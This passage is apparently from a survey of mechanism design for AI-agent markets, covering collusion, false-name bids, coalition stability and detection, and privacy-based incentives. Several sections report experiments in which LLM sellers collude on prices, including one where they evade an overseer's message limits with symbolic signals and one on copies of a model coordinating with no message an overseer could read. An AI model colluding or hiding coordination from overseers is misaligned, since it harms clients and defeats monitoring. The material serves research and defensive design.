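Jurca and Faltings respond by comparing each report with at least four others. Even a good plumber sometimes does bad work, so honest reviews are rarely unanimous. The website can pay most for a report that agrees with all but one of the others, which makes honesty more profitable than unanimity. Jurca and Faltings use an optimisation program to find suitable payments. The remedy fails if all the customers collude and can share their payments, because they could then choose the set of reviews that pays the most in total and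 assign one member to disagree.

Most coalitions include only some of the agents. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (Han, Tao and colleagues, 2025) characterises how large a group must be before it can gain by misreporting. In the paper's example, 100 agents each see a high or low signal, and two-thirds of signals are high. An agent with a high signal believes there is a 0.8 probability that another agent's signal is also high, and an agent with a low signal believes there is a 0.6 probability that another's is also low. Each agent is paid its average Brier score against the other 99.

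| Agent's report | Score if the other reports high | Score if the other reports low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| Low | 0.28 | 0.68 |

If everyone is honest, an agent earns about 0.627 on average. Suppose $k$ agents agree to report high whatever they see. Each scores 0.92 against every other member and 0.52 on average against every honest agent, so it earns

$$0.52 + 0.40 \times \frac{k-1}{99}.$$

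This exceeds 0.627 when the group has at least 28 members. The same calculation for a panel of 10 gives a group of 4.

The group may need to be larger if its members are cautious. Han and colleagues distinguish agents that join when they gain on average from agents that join only if they do not lose under either signal. A member with a low signal would have earned 0.52 if everyone had been honest. Under the agreement it expects

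$$0.20 + 0.72 \times \frac{k-1}{99},$$

which reaches 0.52 when $k = 45$. In a group of 28 to 44, members gain on average, but those with low signals do worse than they would if everyone were honest. Some may even want to break the agreement. In a group of 30, a member with a low signal earns 0.41 by reporting high and 0.45 by reporting honestly, so an agreement of this size needs some way to hold members to it.

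Comparing reports with facts avoids the problem when the designer can check the facts. The audited scoring rule that Zhou and colleagues tested does this, but its Clarke payment brings back the opportunity that B and C exploited. Suppose two agents compete for one place and believe their contributions are relevant with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6. The first wins and pays 0.6. If the second reports 0.1 instead, the first saves 0.5 and the second loses $0.5^2 = 0.25$ in expected score, so together they gain 0.25. With a weight $\eta$ on the score, a pair can gain at most $1/(4\eta)$ in this way. A weight of 5 would cut that to 0.05, but the platform would have to pay out much larger scores.

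### Raising the price of a bribe

A designer that cannot remove the gain from collusion can try to make it cost more than it brings in. Sun and colleagues consider a committee of evaluators that decides whether a client should pay for an agent's work. To get bad work approved, the agent has to buy $t$ votes. Each evaluator puts up a bond $b$ for the job and loses it with probability $q$ if it approves bad work. An evaluator that cares only about money will then want at least $qb$ for its vote, so the bribes cost at least $tqb$ per success. If approval is worth $g$ to the agent, the bribes do not pay when

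$$b > \frac{g}{tq}.$$

If a coalition needs three votes to gain 30, and each member has a 20% chance of losing their bond, each bond must be larger than 50. The lost bonds must also leave the coalition, because a fine paid to one of its members would not deter the coalition.

Bonds do not help against an agent that can get bad work approved without bribes, for example by exploiting a mistake that all the evaluators make. Bonds also require evidence that an approval was wrong. For subjective work, such evidence may not exist, so $q$ would be zero and no bond would be large enough.

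## How coalitions arise among AI agents

In the sale of two tasks, C can help B by reporting a cost of 9 instead of 5, and this could come about in several ways. B and C might agree on it by exchanging messages. One firm might run both agents and set C's report. Or the two might be copies of one model that arrive at matching reports without any contact. A remedy for one of these may not work for another. A ban on messages doesn't stop a firm that runs both agents, and an identity check doesn't stop copies that belong to different firms.

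### One bidder with two names

A participant that controls several agents can coordinate them without bribes or trust, because every gain goes to the same owner. If accounts are easy to open, the participant can also invent agents by sending a *false-name report* from each extra account, and the mechanism will treat each one as a separate agent.

Suppose a seller offers two items by VCG. Bidder 1 values the pair at 10, bidder 2 values it at 7, and neither values a single item. If both are honest, bidder 1 wins and pays 7. If bidder 2 instead opens two accounts and bids 10 for one item from each, the false bids total 20 and win. Each account pays the best total the other bids could reach without it, which is 10, minus their total at the chosen outcome, which is also 10, so it pays $10 - 10 = 0$. Bidder 2 gets both items for free and gains 7, while total value falls from 10 to 7 and the seller's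 revenue falls from 7 to 0.

Two separate agents could do the same by agreement, as in the sale of two server hours. Here, one owner is behind both bids.

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, call a mechanism *false-name-proof* if each participant's dominant strategy is to report truthfully under a single name. They prove that when bidders can bid on bundles of items, no false-name-proof auction always gives the items to the bidders who value them most. The proof works with any suitable numbers, for example these:

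1. Two bidders each want a different item and value it at 10. A rival values the pair at 12. The two single-item bidders must win. Either would still win by reporting anything above 2, so a truthful auction cannot charge either of them more than 2.
2. Now one bidder values each item at 10 and the pair at 20, against the same rival. It must win both items. By splitting itself into two names it could recreate the first situation and pay at most 4, so the auction cannot charge it more than 4 under its own name.
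3. Finally, a bidder values each item at 5 and the pair at 10, against the same rival. The rival must win. But if the bidder reports 10 for each item and 20 for the pair, it gets both for at most 4 and gains at least 6. Honesty is therefore not its best strategy.

A designer can make an auction false-name-proof by giving up some value. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2019) cites a result that, under reasonable conditions, such an auction for $m$ items can guarantee at most $2/(m+1)$ of the best total value. The limit is two-thirds for two items and one-fifth for nine.

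### When extra names don't help

In a second-price auction of a single item, an extra bid can only raise the price that its owner pays. Extra names are also useless in the task sale. If A, which can do one task, adds a fictitious seller, the new report either changes nothing, lowers A's own fee or wins a second task that A cannot do. (A firm that runs both B and C can still raise the fee, because it can make a real competitor report a higher cost.)

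Yokoo and colleagues give a general condition under which VCG is safe. Let $U(Y)$ be the best total value that a set of bidders $Y$ can get from the items. The condition is that a group of newcomers $W$ adds no more to a large set of bidders than to a smaller set within it:

$$U(Z \cup W) - U(Z) \;\le\; U(Y \cup W) - U(Y) \quad \text{whenever } Y \subseteq Z.$$

The sale of the pair violates this condition. Adding one of the false bids to bidder 1's bid leaves the best total at 10, but adding it when the other false bid is already there raises the best total from 10 to 20. The condition holds when a seller offers identical items and each additional item is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. The auction must also reject reports that violate the condition, because one such report could make it profitable for another bidder to use false names.

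Even where VCG is vulnerable to false names, using them is risky. Suppose a third bidder had wanted only the first item and valued it at 9. Bidder 2's false bids would still have won, but the account bidding on that item would have paid 9, and bidder 2 would have lost 2 overall. Gafni and colleagues study when this risk is enough to keep bidders honest in auctions of two identical items, where each bidder wants either one item or both. With two bidders, if each has at least a two-thirds chance of wanting only one item, bidding honestly under one name is best on average, however the values per item are distributed. With three or more bidders, no probability below 1 is enough for every distribution.

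In the paper's numerical tests, the chance needed to keep bidders honest rises with the number of bidders. One might expect the opposite, since an attacker's bids have to displace more rivals, which should make false names less profitable.

False-name-proofness and resistance to coalitions are separate properties, as Yokoo and colleagues point out. A second-price auction of one item is false-name-proof, but a losing bidder can lower its bid to help the winner. The reverse holds when a seller offers one item at a posted price and chooses at random among those who accept. Without side payments, no coalition can make all its members better off by misreporting, but a bidder can improve its chances with false names, just as it could with accomplices.

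### What identity checks change

Yokoo and colleagues treat the set of names a bidder can use as part of its private information. An identity check is meant to make that set public, and its effect depends on what it ties the account to.

Many agent registries tie an account to a cryptographic key or a network address. Sun and colleagues note that this alone does not limit what a participant can gain by registering again. Bidder 2 could obtain two valid keys and sign one false bid with each. To stop Bidder 2, the seller needs to know who owns each account, so that it can combine bids from the same owner or reject one of them. Checking which model is behind an account would not help, since two firms may use the same model and one firm may use several.

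Another approach is to make extra names worthless. Sun and colleagues describe Kleros, a dispute-resolution service that chooses jurors with probability proportional to the money they have staked. Splitting 100 coins among ten names does not change a participant's total weight. This works for votes and lotteries, where the designer can choose the weights. It would not have protected the sale of the pair, because the auction would still have counted the two bids of 10 in full.

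If the seller knows who owns each account, bidder 2 has to recruit another firm. That firm would win an item it doesn't want and have to hand it over to bidder 2, so the two firms need an agreement that both will keep. Ownership checks therefore make this manipulation harder but not impossible.

### Which agreements last

Game theorists use *hedonic games* to study which agents will group together. In these games, each agent ranks the groups it could belong to based only on which other agents are in them. An outcome is a *partition*, which puts every agent in exactly one group (possibly alone). There are two common tests of whether a partition will last.

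- A partition is *Nash stable* if no single agent would rather move to another existing group or work alone.
- A partition is in the *core* if no set of agents could form a new group that all of them strictly prefer to their present ones.

Suppose three agents can combine to do work, with the following payoffs for each member.

| Group | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2 | 2 | 2 |
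| 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | – |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No partition in this example is both Nash stable and in the core. If all three agents work together, none wants to leave alone, so the partition is Nash stable. But agents 1 and 2 would both gain by leaving together, so it isn't in the core. If they do leave, no set of agents can improve on the result, so the new partition is in the core. It isn't Nash stable, though, because agent 3 would like to join them, and Nash stability doesn't depend on whether they would let it in.

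The core is the more relevant test for joint misreporting, because it considers moves that several agents make together.

### A stable team is not always a truthful one

Papers on AI agents sometimes use "incentive compatible" to mean that agents want to stay in a team. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Internet of Agentic AI*, describe a network in which agents in different organisations find one another and form temporary teams. A hospital might recruit an imaging agent from one organisation and a summarising agent from another. If member $i$ receives a reward $w_i$, its effort costs $c_i$ and its communication costs $C_i$, its payoff is

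$$\pi_i = w_i - c_i - C_i.$$

Yang and Zhu call the team incentive compatible if $\pi_i \ge \pi_i^{\text{out}}$ for every member, where $\pi_i^{\text{out}}$ is what the member could get elsewhere. They assume that only one task is available at a time and set $\pi_i^{\text{out}} = 0$, so the condition means only that no member loses by taking part. Economists usually call this condition *individual rationality*, and it does not involve reports.

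A team can meet this condition while its members lie to one another. Suppose a task pays 12, and its total cost is 3 for one member and 4 for the other. Each member reports its cost, and the team repays the reported costs and splits the rest equally. If both are honest, 5 is left over and each gains 2.5. If the member with a cost of 3 reports 7, only 1 is left over. That member receives 7.5 and gains 4.5, while the other gains 0.5. Both still prefer taking part to getting nothing, so the team is incentive compatible in Yang and Zhu's sense, even though one member gained an extra 2 by lying.

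Outside offers would limit such lies but not eliminate them. If the honest member could earn 1 on another task, its partner could safely report a cost of 6, but the honest member would leave if its partner reported 7. Yang and Zhu leave the case of several simultaneous tasks to future work.

Stable coalitions can also harm the designer. B and C's arrangement in the task sale is stable because B keeps 3 and C receives 1, and both would lose by ending it. A client wants honest teams to last and colluding ones to break up, so evidence that agents form stable coalitions is not reassuring by itself.

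### Guo's coalition protocol

Guo proposes Coalition-of-Thought, a way for language-model agents to form Nash-stable groups. Each agent looks up to two moves ahead to decide whether to stay in its group or switch, and the mechanism verifies that each move is the agent's best response. Guo tested this on hedonic games with 4, 8 and 16 agents.

| Method | Games ending in a Nash-stable partition |
|---|---|
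| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks for step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% |
| Standard prompting | 41.8% |

Each rate combines all three group sizes, so the results don't show whether stability falls as groups get larger. The protocol also changes both the reasoning and the verification of moves. If the other methods had no verification, some of the improvement may come from the verification.

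Guo proves that the partition is Nash stable with probability at least

$$1 - n\varepsilon - \eta,$$

where $n$ is the number of agents, $\varepsilon$ is the violation rate of each agent and $\eta$ is the probability that looking two moves ahead misses something important about the agents' preferences. The proof adds up the ways in which the protocol can fail.

At GPT-4's measured violation rate of 15.7%, the bound is at best 37% for four agents and 6% for six. For seven or more it is negative, so it guarantees nothing. To guarantee 73.2% with 16 agents, the violation rate would have to be below 1.7% even if $\eta$ were zero.

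The violation rate comes from strategic games and may also not apply to decisions about joining groups. If every agent independently made a mistake with probability 0.157 and any mistake destroyed stability, about 51% of games with four agents would end in a stable partition, 26% with eight and 7% with sixteen. The observed share of stable partitions is much higher, so either agents make fewer mistakes in these games or many of their mistakes don't destroy stability.

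The other unknown, $\eta$, can present a more serious problem, because some hedonic games have no Nash-stable partition. Suppose agent 1 wants to work with agent 2, but agent 2 wants to work alone. Agent 2 leaves whenever they are together, and agent 1 joins it whenever they are apart. No protocol can succeed in this game, however well the agents reason, so the bound holds only if $n\varepsilon + \eta$ is at least 1. A designer who doesn't know how often such games occur cannot give a useful value for $\eta$.

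Guo's guarantee covers moves by one agent at a time, not joint moves by several agents. The thesis also takes each agent's preferences from scores that a language model gives to the possible groups. A partition can be stable according to those scores even if an agent has misstated its scores to get into a better group.

### Sellers that can exchange messages

Several experiments have tested whether language models coordinate when they would gain from it. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five buyers and five sellers traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller \$80 and was worth \$100 to a buyer. Each round worked like the double auction that Erdogan and colleagues used, with matched pairs trading at the midpoint of their prices. All the agents in the main comparisons ran on GPT-4.1 and were told to maximise profit.

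Agrawal and colleagues varied three conditions. The first was whether sellers could send one another a message each round. In some sessions, an overseer agent read the messages and, if it found clear collusion, limited all later messages to five characters. In others, the chief executive told each seller in a message that management was tracking the average price of its trades and would decommission it if its margins were too low.

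| Condition | Average trade price | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | \$87.71 | \$613 |
| Messages | \$90.52 | \$451 |
| Messages and oversight | \$86.24 | \$365 |
| Messages and pressure | \$96.26 | \$378 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | \$96.16 | \$450 |

Messages raised the average price by about 3%, but with ten sessions per condition, the 95% intervals for the prices with and without messages overlap. The sellers' private plans and asking prices are clearer evidence of coordination. The plans mentioned coordination more often when sellers could communicate, and the asking prices became more alike over the session. The sellers held out for high prices and made fewer trades, so their profits were lower on average, although profits varied widely between sessions.

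Oversight lowered prices by over \$4, but sellers still tried to coordinate. After the overseer cut sellers' messages to five characters, some sent a single down arrow or a wavy line, apparently to suggest lowering or holding prices. When the chief executive applied pressure, oversight made almost no difference.

The effect of pressure is harder to interpret as collusion. The message rewarded a high average price per trade rather than total profit, so a seller that believed it would have reason to ask for more even if no other seller did. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that pressure may have made each seller more stubborn without any coordination.

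Their competitive price of \$90, halfway between cost and value, is also partly a convention. With five identical buyers and five identical sellers, all of them could trade at any price between \$80 and \$100. At \$96, sellers get most of the gains from each trade, but they might also do that by bargaining hard, without colluding.

Agents can communicate in groups much larger than ten traders. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had found a way to communicate and work together. The case did not involve reports to a mechanism.

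### Copies of one model

Agents that run on the same model may coordinate without exchanging messages. Suppose four copies take part in the task sale, each with a cost of 5, and the client will pay at most 12 per task. If all four report 5, the fee is 5 and no copy makes a profit. If all four report 12, the client picks two at random and pays them 12 each, so each copy's expected profit is 3.5.

VCG's guarantee still applies. If the other three report 12, a copy that reports 5 is certain of a task and gains 7, which is more than the 3.5 it would expect from reporting 12. But this argument holds the other reports fixed. A copy that expects the others to reason exactly as it does may think that they will report whatever it reports. It would then compare 3.5 if all report 12 with 0 if all report 5, and choose to report 12. The copies would do this without making an agreement or sending any message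 that an overseer could read.

Copies can also behave alike by accident. If training has given a model a habit of opening with a high price, all its copies will open high, and each will find that the others have not undercut it.

Experiments on pricing give some indirect evidence about how much it matters that agents are copies. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, placed four sellers in a simulated market for 200 rounds. Each made a similar product at a cost of 1 and could see everyone's past prices, but could not send messages. Lee measured collusion by how far average profit $\bar\pi$ had risen from its competitive level $\pi^N$ towards the level $\pi^M$ that a single monopolist would earn:

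$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}.$$

The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. Keeping prices high requires each seller to pass up a large immediate gain. If three sellers charge 2.05 and the fourth cuts its price to 1.50, its profit for that round rises from 0.20 to 0.34, while the profit of each of the others falls to 0.08.

Lee ran 20 markets for each mix of models. When all four sellers used the same model, the results were as follows.

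| Model used by all four sellers | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | None |

Being copies of one another is therefore not enough for agents to collude profitably. The GPT-5 nano sellers' prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove customers away, so the sellers were not competing either.

Taken together, markets that mixed models were not significantly less collusive than markets made up of copies of one model. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the single-model markets of the same models, because Gemini opened with the highest price and the others raised theirs in response. Markets that included Claude were less collusive, because Claude opened lower and cut its price when its rivals did. Only the market with one seller of each model was significantly less collusive than the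 average market of copies.

In mixed markets, Gemini raised the price, but DeepSeek earned the largest share of the profit, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. The other sellers priced a few cents below Gemini and took some of its customers. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. A regulator that looked for the seller with unusual profits would therefore miss the one that had set the high price.

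Lee used the cheapest model from each provider with reasoning at its lowest setting, so stronger models may behave differently. But other experiments also found that variety among models is a weak defence against collusion. Lee cites Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), who found that pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that differences in model size alone do little to prevent collusion and can support it, with the larger model setting a high price and the smaller one following.

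Patience seems to matter more. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, identical patient agents raised prices by 57% when running on a recent closed-source model and by 22% when running on DeepSeek-R1. Short-sighted agents brought prices down. This fits the theory, because a seller that doesn't undercut its rivals gives up profit now and gains only if they keep their prices high later.

Operators may also make their agents collude without meaning to. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), an optimisation process rewrote pricing agents' prompts over three rounds. The prompts gradually acquired rules for keeping a steady discount relative to competitors, avoiding ties and noticing the prices at which customers leave. Sellers that follow such rules can raise their prices in parallel. An operator that kept whichever prompt earned the most could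 get the same result without asking for coordination.

Telling agents not to collude has had mixed results. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that its agents' pricing was sensitive to such instructions. In the study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but an external system that enforced the prohibition did.

Evidence from real markets is older and concerns simpler software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024). In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

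All these sellers set their own prices over many rounds, under rules that did not make a truthful price their best choice. The experiments show that language models can keep prices high together, with or without exchanging messages. They do not measure how often models would jointly misreport to a mechanism such as VCG, where honest reporting is a dominant strategy for each agent and a one-off sale has no later round in which to reward cooperation.

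Evaluators that share a model can act like a coalition even when none of them gains from it. Sun and colleagues point out that evaluators with the same model, prompts or sources tend to make the same mistakes. If five independent evaluators are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong less than 1% of the time, but if the five are copies that always agree, the majority is wrong 10% of the time.

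### Finding a coalition from its behaviour

A designer that cannot prevent coalitions might try to detect them. Guo treats this as a learning problem. For each possible coalition there is a hypothesis that this coalition is manipulating, and a detector has to pick the right one from the groups it observes. Guo defines the *Strategic Manipulation Dimension* $d$ as the largest number of observations that this set of hypotheses can classify in every possible way, a standard measure of complexity known as the VC dimension. The number of observations needed is then at most of order

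$$\frac{d}{\gamma^2 \lambda^2 e^2}\,\log\frac{n}{\delta}.$$

Here, $\gamma$ is the probability of manipulation, $\lambda$ is how clearly manipulated outcomes differ from honest ones, $e$ is the error that the designer will tolerate, and $\delta$ is the probability that the detector does worse than that. (Guo writes $\varepsilon$ for $e$, which would clash with the violation rate.)

A simple set of hypotheses reduces the amount of data needed. With 100 agents there are 4,950 possible pairs, so $d$ is at most 12 if only pairs can collude, but could be as high as 100 if any set of agents can. The other terms can matter much more. If $\gamma$, $\lambda$ and $e$ are all 0.1, the denominator alone multiplies the number of observations by a million.

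Guo also claims that detection is NP-hard for coalitions of three or more, but takes only polynomial time when $d$ grows no faster than $\log n$. These claims conflict for coalitions of exactly three, because their dimension $d$ grows no faster than $\log n$, so by Guo's own result detecting them takes polynomial time. Searching every set of three is also fast if each one is easy to check, since 100 agents form only 161,700 such sets. Detection could still be hard if checking a single set is hard, or if coalitions can be large, since 100 agents have over $10^{20}$ possible coalitions of twenty.

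Guo applies the hardness claim to a compliance assistant that serves an institution, its regulators and its auditors. Guo concludes that a coalition of all three cannot be detected statistically and so must be prevented. But three parties can form only one coalition of three, and NP-hardness describes how the computation needed grows with the size of the problem, so it does not show that detecting this coalition is hard. Separating the parties' duties may still be sensible for other reasons.

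In tests on standard coalition games, Guo's detector was right 94.2% of the time, compared with 67.4% for a comparison method. Its usefulness depends on how common manipulation is. If 10 games in 1,000 involve manipulation and the detector is equally accurate on honest and manipulated games, it would flag about 9 of the 10, along with about 57 honest games. Roughly six out of seven flagged games would therefore be honest.

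The client cannot detect some joint lies from a single sale. When C reports a cost of 9, the client sees the same thing it would see if C's cost were 9. The client would need separate evidence of what C's work costs, or many sales in which to notice that C's reported cost is high whenever B stands to gain.

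## What changes as the number of agents grows

The task sale had only four agents, so C could raise the fee from 5 to 9 with one false report. In a larger sale, a single agent has less influence. Suppose $n$ sellers have costs spread evenly from 0 to 1. The client hires the cheaper half and pays each of them the lowest cost reported by any seller it rejects. If everyone is honest, the price is about 0.50. Neighbouring costs are about $1/n$ apart, so if the cheapest rejected seller withdraws, the price rises by only about $1/n$.

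A coalition that makes up a fixed share of the sellers keeps its influence as $n$ grows. If the 5% of sellers with costs just above 0.50 withdraw, the next available seller has a cost of 0.55, so the price rises to 0.55 whatever $n$ is.

| Sellers | Price rise if one withdraws | If five withdraw | If 5% withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |

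The sellers who withdraw lose nothing, because the client would not have hired them anyway. The result depends on which 5% withdraw. If a random 5% of all sellers withdrew, the price would rise only to about 0.526, and half of those who withdrew would give up paid work.

A larger market makes such a coalition harder to organise, since it needs 500 members among 10,000 sellers but only 5 among 100. Each hired seller also has less reason to help pay the bribe. A withdrawal near the margin adds about 0.5 to the client's total bill whatever $n$ is, but with 10,000 sellers that gain is split among the 5,000 who are hired, so each would rather let the others pay. A firm that runs many of the sellers does not have this problem.

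### Strategy-proofness in the large

A seller acting alone has no reason to lie in that sale, however small the sale is. Large numbers matter more when the rules are not strategy-proof. Suppose the client instead pays every seller it hires the highest cost any of them reported. The last seller hired then sets its own price and can raise its report almost to the next seller's. It gains about 0.01 with 100 sellers and about 0.0001 with 10,000.

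If the client instead pays each seller what it asks for, a larger market does not reduce the gain from overstating costs. A seller with a cost of 0.10 can ask for just under 0.50 and gain almost 0.40.

Azevedo and Budish (2016), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, turn this difference into a general test. Let $\phi^n(r_i, m)$ be the lottery over outcomes that agent $i$ faces if it reports $r_i$ and the other $n-1$ agents draw their reports independently from a distribution $m$. A mechanism is *strategy-proof in the large* if, for every $m$ that gives each type some probability and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a market size beyond which

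$$u_i\big(\phi^n(\theta_i, m); \theta_i\big) \;\ge\; u_i\big(\phi^n(r_i, m); \theta_i\big) - \varepsilon$$

for every true type $\theta_i$ and misreport $r_i$.

This is a stronger condition than approximate Bayesian incentive compatibility, because honesty must be nearly best for every such distribution, so an agent with mistaken beliefs about the others still has little reason to lie. It is weaker than approximate strategy-proofness, because the agent does not know the others' exact reports. Not knowing them matters when one report can change the result. In a majority vote with 100 other voters, one vote is decisive if the others split evenly. If they each vote independently and with equal probability for either side, this happens about 8% of the time. With 10,000 other voters, it happens about 0.8% of the time, but a voter who knew of an exact tie would still be decisive.

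Many mechanisms pass because they are *envy-free*, which means no agent prefers another agent's outcome to its own. An agent that copies another's report can gain only if it prefers the other agent's outcome, which envy-freeness rules out, or if it benefits from changing the overall distribution of reports, which one agent in a large market can hardly do. Azevedo and Budish show that the possible gain shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of agents. For mechanisms that are envy-free only after a lottery has broken ties, the rate is roughly $1/n^{1/4}$. A hundredfold increase in agents divides the first bound by about 10 and the second by only about 3.

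| Problem | Manipulable at any size | Strategy-proof in the large |
|---|---|---|
| Selling many identical items | Winners pay their own bids | Winners all pay the market-clearing price |
| Assigning single places | The Boston mechanism, which favours students who rank a school first | Probabilistic serial |
| Assigning bundles of courses | A draft in which students take turns | An approximate market with equal budgets |
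| Matching two sides | Priority matching | Deferred acceptance |

The evidence from people fits this division. Azevedo and Budish cite studies of government securities auctions in which bidders shaded their bids considerably when they paid what they bid, but only negligibly when everyone paid the same price, with as few as 13 bidders. The Wharton School adopted the equal-budget market to allocate courses in 2013, and told students that they could not influence prices because each was only one of 1,600.

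A designer gives up little by insisting on this property in a large market. Azevedo and Budish start from any mechanism whose Bayesian equilibrium changes only slightly when beliefs change slightly. They add software that collects the agents' types, works out their distribution and plays the equilibrium strategies for that distribution. In the limit, honest reports to the software produce the same outcomes as the original equilibrium. *The Generalized Random Priority Mechanism with Budgets* (Hashimoto, 2013) gives a stronger result for allocation problems: a mechanism that is exactly incentive compatible at every market size and can approximate any incentive-compatible mechanism for a continuum of agents.

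The guarantee still holds if a common event changes everyone's costs, provided the reports are independent given the event. Honesty is nearly best under each distribution that could result, so it is nearly best on average over them. But the guarantee assumes that an agent's own report does not change the distribution it faces. A copy of a shared model may expect the other copies to make the same report it does, and a coalition of 5% of the agents does shift the distribution.

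### Privacy as a limit on lying

*Differential privacy* was developed to protect people whose data go into published statistics. It limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, observed that the same limit leaves an agent little to gain by lying and gives some protection against coalitions.

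A randomised mechanism $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two lists of reports $r$ and $r'$ that differ in one agent's report, and any set of outcomes $S$,

$$\Pr[M(r') \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(r) \in S].$$

If utilities lie between 0 and 1, a lie can multiply an agent's expected utility by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so it can add at most $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$. A coalition of $t$ agents changes $t$ reports. Changing them one at a time multiplies the limit by $e^{\varepsilon}$ at each step, so each member gains at most

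$$e^{t\varepsilon} - 1.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound takes these values:

| Agents misreporting together | Largest gain for each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.105 |
| 100 | 1.718 |

Utilities range from 0 to 1, so the last figure doesn't limit how much each coalition member can gain. The slightly tighter bound $1 - e^{-t\varepsilon}$ gives 0.63 for a hundred agents, which is still most of the range. If coalition members can pay each other, their combined gain matters, and the bound on it is $t$ times as large.

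The number of agents does not appear in the bound, but a larger group can have the same protection with less random error. Suppose agents vote between two options, and the mechanism chooses each with probability proportional to $e^{\varepsilon q/2}$, where $q$ is its number of votes. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an option with 55% of the votes wins only 51% of the time among 100 agents, but 99.3% of the time among 10,000. In the larger group, bribing ten majority voters to switch sides would barely change that probability, while bribing 500 would reduce it to 50%.

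A designer could also make $\varepsilon$ smaller as the number of agents $n$ grows, for instance by setting it to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The gain from lying alone would then approach zero. But a coalition with a fixed share $s$ of the agents has $t = sn$ members, so $t\varepsilon = s\sqrt{n}$ and the bound gets weaker as $n$ grows.

Another drawback of privacy as an incentive is that an agent whose report hardly affects the outcome gains almost nothing from honesty either. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2010) addresses this by occasionally running a second mechanism only to penalize lies. Suppose a lie gains at most 0.01 in the private mechanism and loses 0.5 in the second. Honesty is then best if the second mechanism runs at least 2% of the time. To deter ten agents who could each gain 0.105, it would have to run about 17% of the time. When agents' values are private,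 the paper's combined mechanism is exactly strategy-proof, and its result falls short of the best possible by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{n}$.

### Projects that almost never go ahead

Having little influence can also make agents less honest. Suppose $n$ firms could share a security service that costs 0.4 per firm. Each firm's benefit is known only to that firm and is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The average benefit is 0.5, so in a large group the service is almost certainly worth buying. But one firm's report hardly affects whether the purchase goes ahead, so each firm does best to claim a small benefit in order to pay a small share.

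George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that no mechanism solves this problem if participation is voluntary and the payments have to cover the cost. As the group grows, the probability that the project goes ahead falls to zero, even if it is almost certainly worthwhile.

A short calculation shows why in this example. To stop firms with larger benefits from claiming $v$, the mechanism has to leave them some profit. With benefits spread evenly from 0 to 1, the result is that a firm with benefit $v$ contributes to the budget, on average, as if it could pay only $2v - 1$. Let $x$ be 1 if the project goes ahead and 0 if not, and let $P$ be the probability that it does. The payments can cover the cost only if

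$$\mathbb{E}\Big[x\sum_i (2v_i - 1)\Big] \;\ge\; 0.4\,nP.$$

The sum has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n/3}$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the left side is at most $\sqrt{P}\sqrt{n/3}$. Rearranging gives

$$P \;\le\; \frac{1}{0.48\,n} \;\approx\; \frac{2.1}{n}.$$

| Firms | Probability that the project is worth its cost | Most often it can go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 21% |
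| 100 | 99.97% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 0.2% |

The seller market avoids this because a seller that asks too much loses the work, whereas here a firm that pays nothing still gets the service. The project can go ahead if the organiser can exclude firms that do not pay, or can charge every firm 0.4 whether or not it agrees. Compulsory payment leaves about 40% of the firms worse off because their benefits are below 0.4.

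### Information divided among many senders

A decision may depend on information that is spread thinly across many agents who all want the same answer. Best, Quigley and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Confer*, study $N$ senders who advise a receiver on whether to accept a project. Each sender sees a signal $s_i$ with an average of zero, and the signals are independent. The quality of the project is

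$$\omega = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{s_i}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{N}$ keeps the overall uncertainty the same, so as senders are added, each holds a smaller share of the same information. If the receiver accepts, it gets $\omega + r$ and each sender gets $\omega + b$, with $b > r$. When $\omega$ lies between $-b$ and $-r$, the senders want the receiver to accept, but the receiver does not want to. The receiver cannot pay the senders, and because their signals are independent, it cannot check one report against another.

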